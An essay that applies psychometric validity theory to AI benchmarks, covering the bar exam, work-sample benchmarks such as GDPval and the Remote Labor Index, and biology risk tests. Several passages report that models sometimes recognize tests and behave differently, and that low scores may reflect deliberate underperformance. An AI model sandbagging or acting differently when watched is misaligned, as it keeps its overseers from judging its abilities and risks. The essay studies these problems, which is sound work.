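The last assumption is that candidates try. In his 1949 textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing*, the American psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished maximum performance, which is the best a person can do, from typical performance, which is what the person usually does. Ability tests are meant to measure the first and personality questionnaires the second. A typist might reach 90 words a minute in a two-minute test but average 60 on an ordinary afternoon. Both figures are correct, but an employer who used the first to estimate a day's output would overestimate it.

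AI benchmarks often mix maximum and typical performance. A developer who chooses the best prompt, allows the most reasoning and counts one success in several attempts as a pass gets a result close to maximum performance. One attempt with an ordinary prompt and the default settings is closer to typical performance. The setting companies call "reasoning effort" controls how much a model reasons before it answers, so it is more like an exam's time limit than a candidate's motivation.

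Schulz and Scheuber draw a related distinction between a model's abilities, or what it can do when a situation calls for it, and its dispositions, or what it does when its abilities are intact. A low score may reflect either. Clinical psychologists have long faced this problem. A patient's low score on a memory test might come from brain damage, poor concentration that day, refusal to cooperate or deliberate underperformance.

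Neuropsychologists therefore check whether a score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure, which they call performance validity. They use evidence that doesn't depend on the score itself, such as a recognition test with two options per question. A patient might see 50 pictures and then have to pick each one out from a pair. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of guessing 15 or fewer correctly is only about 1 in 300, so such a low score suggests that the patient recognized many of the pictures and chose the wrong ones on purpose.

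The check can detect deliberate failure, but passing it doesn't show that a patient did their best. A patient who remembers 45 pictures but deliberately scores 30 will pass, and so will one who scores 30 because they are tired. A model's score far below chance would also need more investigation before anyone called it deliberate, because a faulty answer key or a preference for one answer position could produce the same result.

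Effort can also depend on what people think a test is for. The psychologist Martin Orne found that participants who work out what an experimenter expects can produce the expected result. He used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that reveal an experiment's purpose.

Recent language models sometimes recognize that a task is a test, and they may then behave differently from how they behave elsewhere. Their effort can also vary with how a tester presents a task. Training can produce such differences without any human-like motive, such as the laziness or mischief Thorndike suspected in some pupils.

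Examiners can usually assume that candidates want to pass, but there is no similar reason to assume that a model's score is the best it can do. If the questions are new and the marking is sound, a high score is good evidence that the model can answer them, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't.

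## From an exam score to a claim about real work or risk

A law firm wants to know whether a model can prepare a contract, and a government wants to know whether it could help someone make a weapon. An exam score supports a conclusion about either task only with an argument connecting the score to that task. Psychometricians have been working out what such an argument must contain since the 1950s.

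### Three accounts of validity

Early testers usually judged a test by comparing its scores with an accepted outcome. For example, a test for trainee pilots was good if high scorers finished the course more often. This doesn't work for a trait such as anxiety or reasoning, because no single outcome counts as the trait. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that testers write down a theory of how the trait relates to other things, then check its predictions.

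For example, scores on a test of legal reasoning should rise during law school. They should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of legal reasoning and much less with typing speed. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is wrong, and the testers have to find out which. Cronbach and Meehl called these relationships a nomological network. For an established exam, nearly all the evidence about the network comes from human test takers, so a benchmark developer who borrows the exam has to establish the relationships again for models.

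Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service widened the idea in a 1989 chapter called "Validity". He argued that testers have to justify both what they take a score to mean and what people do with it. He also named two general faults. A test can leave out part of the trait it is meant to measure, as a law exam does if candidates never have to negotiate. Its scores can also depend on something irrelevant, such as clues in the answer options. If using a test harms some group, Messick wanted testers to find out whether one of these faults was responsible.

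Some psychometricians thought this made validity too broad. James Popham agreed that consequences were important but wanted to study them under another name. In 2004 Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a much narrower definition, in which a test is valid if the trait it is meant to measure exists and differences in that trait cause differences in scores. By that definition, a valid test of legal knowledge could still lead to a bad hiring decision. The dispute is partly about what the word "validity" should cover, since all sides would want someone to check the decision.

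Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. He asked testers to write out their argument as a chain of inferences from the test answers to the decision, and to find evidence for each inference. Good evidence for one inference can't make up for missing evidence for another. Kane later directed research at the organisation that writes the bar exam, which makes that exam a fitting example.

### "It passed the bar exam, so it can do a lawyer's work"

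GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, whatever its percentile. The table breaks the inference from passing the exam to doing a lawyer's work into Kane's four links. The last column shows how much each link relies on abilities that human candidates share but the exam doesn't test.

| Link | What someone has to believe | Untested abilities it relies on | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect the quality of the answers | Understanding the law one writes about fluently | Some |
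| Generalization | The candidate would do about as well on another paper | Giving much the same answer tomorrow, or to a reworded question | Some |
| Extrapolation | People who do well on such papers do well at legal work | Remembering instructions, asking for missing facts, checking sources | Heavy |
| Decision | It is sensible to give this candidate the work | Caring about the consequences of a mistake | Heavy |

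Martínez's 50 reruns of the multiple-choice questions are good evidence for part of the generalization link. The essay marks were less certain, and the prompt made a difference, but neither problem is serious enough to turn the pass into a fail.

Extrapolation is much harder to defend. Suppose a tenant asks a lawyer whether she can get her deposit back, and mentions in passing that she has already moved out. An exam question would give every relevant fact in one paragraph, but the lawyer has to notice that page 7 of the lease is missing, ask when the tenant gave notice, remember her answer next week and check that the statute is still in force. Examiners can assume that human candidates have these skills or will learn them in their first months at a firm.

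One of these untested abilities, producing a correct answer with a correct source, soon proved important. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested AI tools from two large legal publishers on legal research questions. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17 and 33 percent of the questions, and GPT-4 by itself did worse. Some of the questions were deliberately tricky, so the rate in an ordinary office was probably lower. Still, nobody could have predicted the rate from the bar exam result, because the exam's multiple-choice half provides the answers to choose from and requires no sources.

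The decision link also gives the exam more weight than American states do. Most require a law degree, a separate ethics exam and a character investigation before they license anyone. A lawyer who invents a precedent can also be fined or disbarred, but a model has no licence, so a firm that uses one has to decide who will check its work and answer for its mistakes.

### How well exams predict work among people

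In *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test*, Jason Scott, Stephen Goggin and colleagues compared the bar results of recently admitted Nevada lawyers with ratings of their work from supervisors, other lawyers and judges. They found little relationship between the two.

This makes the exam look worse than it is, because people who failed never became lawyers and so nobody could rate their work. Leaving out the weakest candidates reduces the correlation, much as height would predict little about success in a basketball league where everyone is tall. Statisticians can estimate the correlation for all candidates with the formula:

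r_c = ru/√(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among those who got in, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those who got in. If r is 0.20 and u is 1.5, the corrected correlation is about 0.29.

These corrections strongly affect the evidence about hiring tests. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed decades of research and estimated that job performance had a correlation of 0.51 with tests of general mental ability and 0.54 with work samples, in which applicants do part of the job. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that many such figures had been corrected upward too much. They estimated correlations of 0.31 for mental ability, 0.33 for work samples and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge.

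A correlation of 0.40 means that test scores account for 16 percent of the variation in performance. That is useful to an employer with hundreds of applicants, but a weak basis for predicting how any one of them will perform. Work samples do no better than knowledge tests. A written test can stand in for the job fairly well when the applicants are people, because they already share most of the abilities it doesn't test. A work sample adds more when the applicant is a model, since it can show whether the model has those abilities.

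### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, investigated how often AI researchers make the argument that validity theory requires. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for those about language model benchmarks. A model and then human reviewers screened the results, leaving 445 benchmarks for 29 experts in machine learning and language processing to examine.

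| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

The first figure could have been worse, but the reviewers judged nearly half of the definitions to be contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. The 16 percent is harder to excuse, because a standard error takes one line of arithmetic and would often show that two models' scores are too close to tell which model is better.

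Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2 percent drew on human exams or other existing material. Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how borrowed questions can mislead. Candidates sit it without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles awkward numbers.

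The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. The review also covers conference papers only up to 2024, so it does not reflect the recent shift towards realistic work.

### Work samples for machines

Employers used work samples long before AI researchers did. During the First World War, the American Army gave recruits the Alpha examination and also trade tests, which required a man who said he could drive a truck to drive one.

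Three benchmarks now test models in a similar way. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes GDPval, for which OpenAI asked experts to write tasks for 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quotation for a buyer of medical equipment. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already sold to clients, such as an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, collects projects that professionals had completed in 55 fields.

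| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 1,490 |
| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| Marking | Experts compare the result with a professional's | Experts compare the result with a professional's | Mostly programs, using a hidden reference |
| What the score counts | Results as good or better | Results a reasonable client would accept as equal or better | Tasks with full marks |
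| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 45.9% (version 1.1) |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fast. When the index appeared in 2025, the best system completed 2.5 percent of its projects. By the following July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) gives Anthropic's November figures of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The index has 240 projects, so the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a single project.

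Better models explain only part of the rise, because the test conditions also changed. The first systems had an hour and a budget of $30 for each project. By July, systems had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. The new conditions are a fairer test of what the technology can do, but they make the early scores look too low beside the later ones.

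Agents' Last Exam has a similar break in its scores. In June the best system got full marks on 24.0 percent of the public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9 percent, but on a revised set of 122 tasks. Gemini's average mark, with partial credit, was 77.4 percent. The gap between 45.9 and 77.4 percent matters to anyone thinking of using the work. In many tasks a single serious fault, such as a cutting tool that would hit the machine, reduces the mark to zero.

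Tests based on samples of real work can produce results that conflict as badly as exam results do. Early in 2026, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71 percent of GDPval tasks but only 2.5 percent of Remote Labor Index projects. A claim that the model "does the work of professionals" would have been roughly right for the GDPval tasks and clearly wrong for the Remote Labor Index projects. The two tests used different reasoning settings and software, but they also covered different kinds of work. GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets and come with all the necessary information, while many Remote Labor Index projects involve video, audio and 3D models.

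Marking is also harder than it is for an exam. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human markers. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of projects, while human markers passed it on 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude block. A marker could discover this only by opening the design software. In Kane's terms, the work sample strengthens the extrapolation link but makes the scoring link harder to support.

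None of the three benchmarks can settle the question about lawyers. Only two of the 122 tasks in the current Agents' Last Exam are legal, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that the index excludes projects that require direct contact with a client. Mercor's APEX-Agents comes closer. One of its tasks is to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains another client's files. The benchmark's top score was 30 percent in February. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent across law, banking and consulting combined. But the model in APEX-Agents gets one written request and never has to find out what the client really wants.

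A test inside a real organisation can include more of this context. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with an average of 65 percent. Astra had scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores are on different scales, so the 33-point difference has no meaning by itself. But Epoch judged the work by the standard it sets for employees, and no model met that standard.

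Models that do well on exams can lack professional knowledge as well as the everyday skills that exams take for granted. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of one system, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attributed this mainly to missing professional knowledge. A model can do very well on MMLU and still not know how an engineer would normally go about a job, because exams test little of that knowledge.

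### Exam scores as evidence of danger

The gap between test scores and real work also affects judgements about safety. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. Someone could reasonably fear that such a model would let an amateur do an expert's laboratory work.

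*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this directly with a randomized trial of 153 novices, who did laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Four of those with models (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 percent).

The trial is good evidence that the question test overstated how much a beginner would gain from the models of the time. Laboratory work takes manual skill, and a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. But the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. An analysis that combined the separate tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large help. The result also does not show how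 much models would help trained biologists, and the models tested were from mid-2025, which makes them old by the end of 2026.

A company deciding on safeguards can't always wait for a better trial. It may sensibly treat a high score on exam questions as a warning and act on it, even though the same score would be far too weak to justify selling the model as a laboratory assistant. Unnecessary safeguards would restrict some users, but ignoring a correct warning could cause enormous harm. As Messick argued about validity, how much evidence is enough depends on how the score is used.

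### Lessons from IQ testing

Philosophers call this reasoning the argument from inductive risk. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) apply it to benchmarks as part of a broader argument that values influence benchmark design from the start. They draw on the history of IQ testing, especially the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on it.

They call intelligence a "thick" concept because calling someone intelligent both describes what that person can do and praises it as worth being able to do. A tester who leaves musical skill out of an intelligence test is therefore judging which abilities are worth having. Binet and Simon's tasks suited their purpose of finding struggling pupils, but nothing in nature determined that intelligence consists of the abilities they tested.

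Some psychologists have tried to use statistics to avoid the problem. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman attributed this to a common factor, which he called g. Researchers can calculate g without defining intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this helps only with the most general level of ability. Researchers still disagree about how to divide up narrower abilities such as memory, and have long worried that g might change depending on the tasks used. Calculating g also doesn't settle whether it is worth measuring, or what a school should do with the result.

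AI benchmarks involve the same choices. SuperGLUE averages eight language tasks into one score for general language understanding, and critics have argued that its developers chose tasks largely for convenience. HELM, a later collection from Stanford, added toxic language detection, and its developers stated explicitly that they chose it for its social importance.

The work benchmarks of 2026 differ widely in the work they test. GDPval began with the industries that contribute most to the American economy. *JobBench* (2026) built 130 tasks from a survey of more than 1,500 workers about which duties they would like to hand over. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject selection by share of the economy and concentrate on fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. A model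 could get much better at work people want to hand over without improving its GDPx score.

These choices also influence what happens next. Teachers who expect little of a pupil with a low IQ score may give that pupil less help, and the next score then seems to confirm the first. Similarly, developers spend money on approaches that do well on popular benchmarks, and those that do badly fall further behind. Sun and colleagues hope to use this effect to draw researchers towards neglected industries by covering them in a test.

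Once someone has chosen a task and a standard, whether a model meets that standard is still a question of fact, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li allow for this kind of neutrality. They advise developers to record the values behind their choices. That seems modest and right, although people can still quote the score without the explanation.

### Do imperfect exams still track progress?

Defenders of exam-style benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms, because they need only claim that models that do better on exams are usually better at other things too. There is good evidence for this. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of many public models on several standard benchmarks. A single factor, similar to Spearman's g, accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. The same year, Jinjie Ni and colleagues built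 a test called MixEval from the existing benchmark questions closest to what people ask online. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.96 with the ranking from users' votes on the website Chatbot Arena.

Evidence from jobs supports the same conclusion. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how models handled over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across nearly all tasks, rather than suddenly on small groups of them. If abilities improve together, scores will rise even on an exam that measures the wrong one. Hardt's argument that rankings can remain valid when scores are faulty supports the same defence.

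The correlations are inflated, though, because studies of AI often mix tiny models with huge ones, and the huge ones score higher on almost any test. The bar exam correlation was too low for the opposite reason, because Nevada's lawyers had all passed, which narrowed the range of scores. A buyer usually has to choose among a few models near the top, where the range is narrow again. The table compares three of them on two work samples from the summer of 2026.

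| Model | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 8.3% |

GPT-5.5 came last of the three models on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects, but first on the other test. Some of the gaps between models are small enough to be luck, but Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 23 of the 240 freelance projects, and nothing in the other test's results suggested that lead. All three models scored above every model previously tested on the Remote Labor Index, and a rough exam can detect that kind of progress.

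Developers of the main indexes seem to have reached a similar view. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and AIME as legacy evaluations. The current index keeps some hard exam questions, though, because they are easy to mark and still separate strong models from weak ones.
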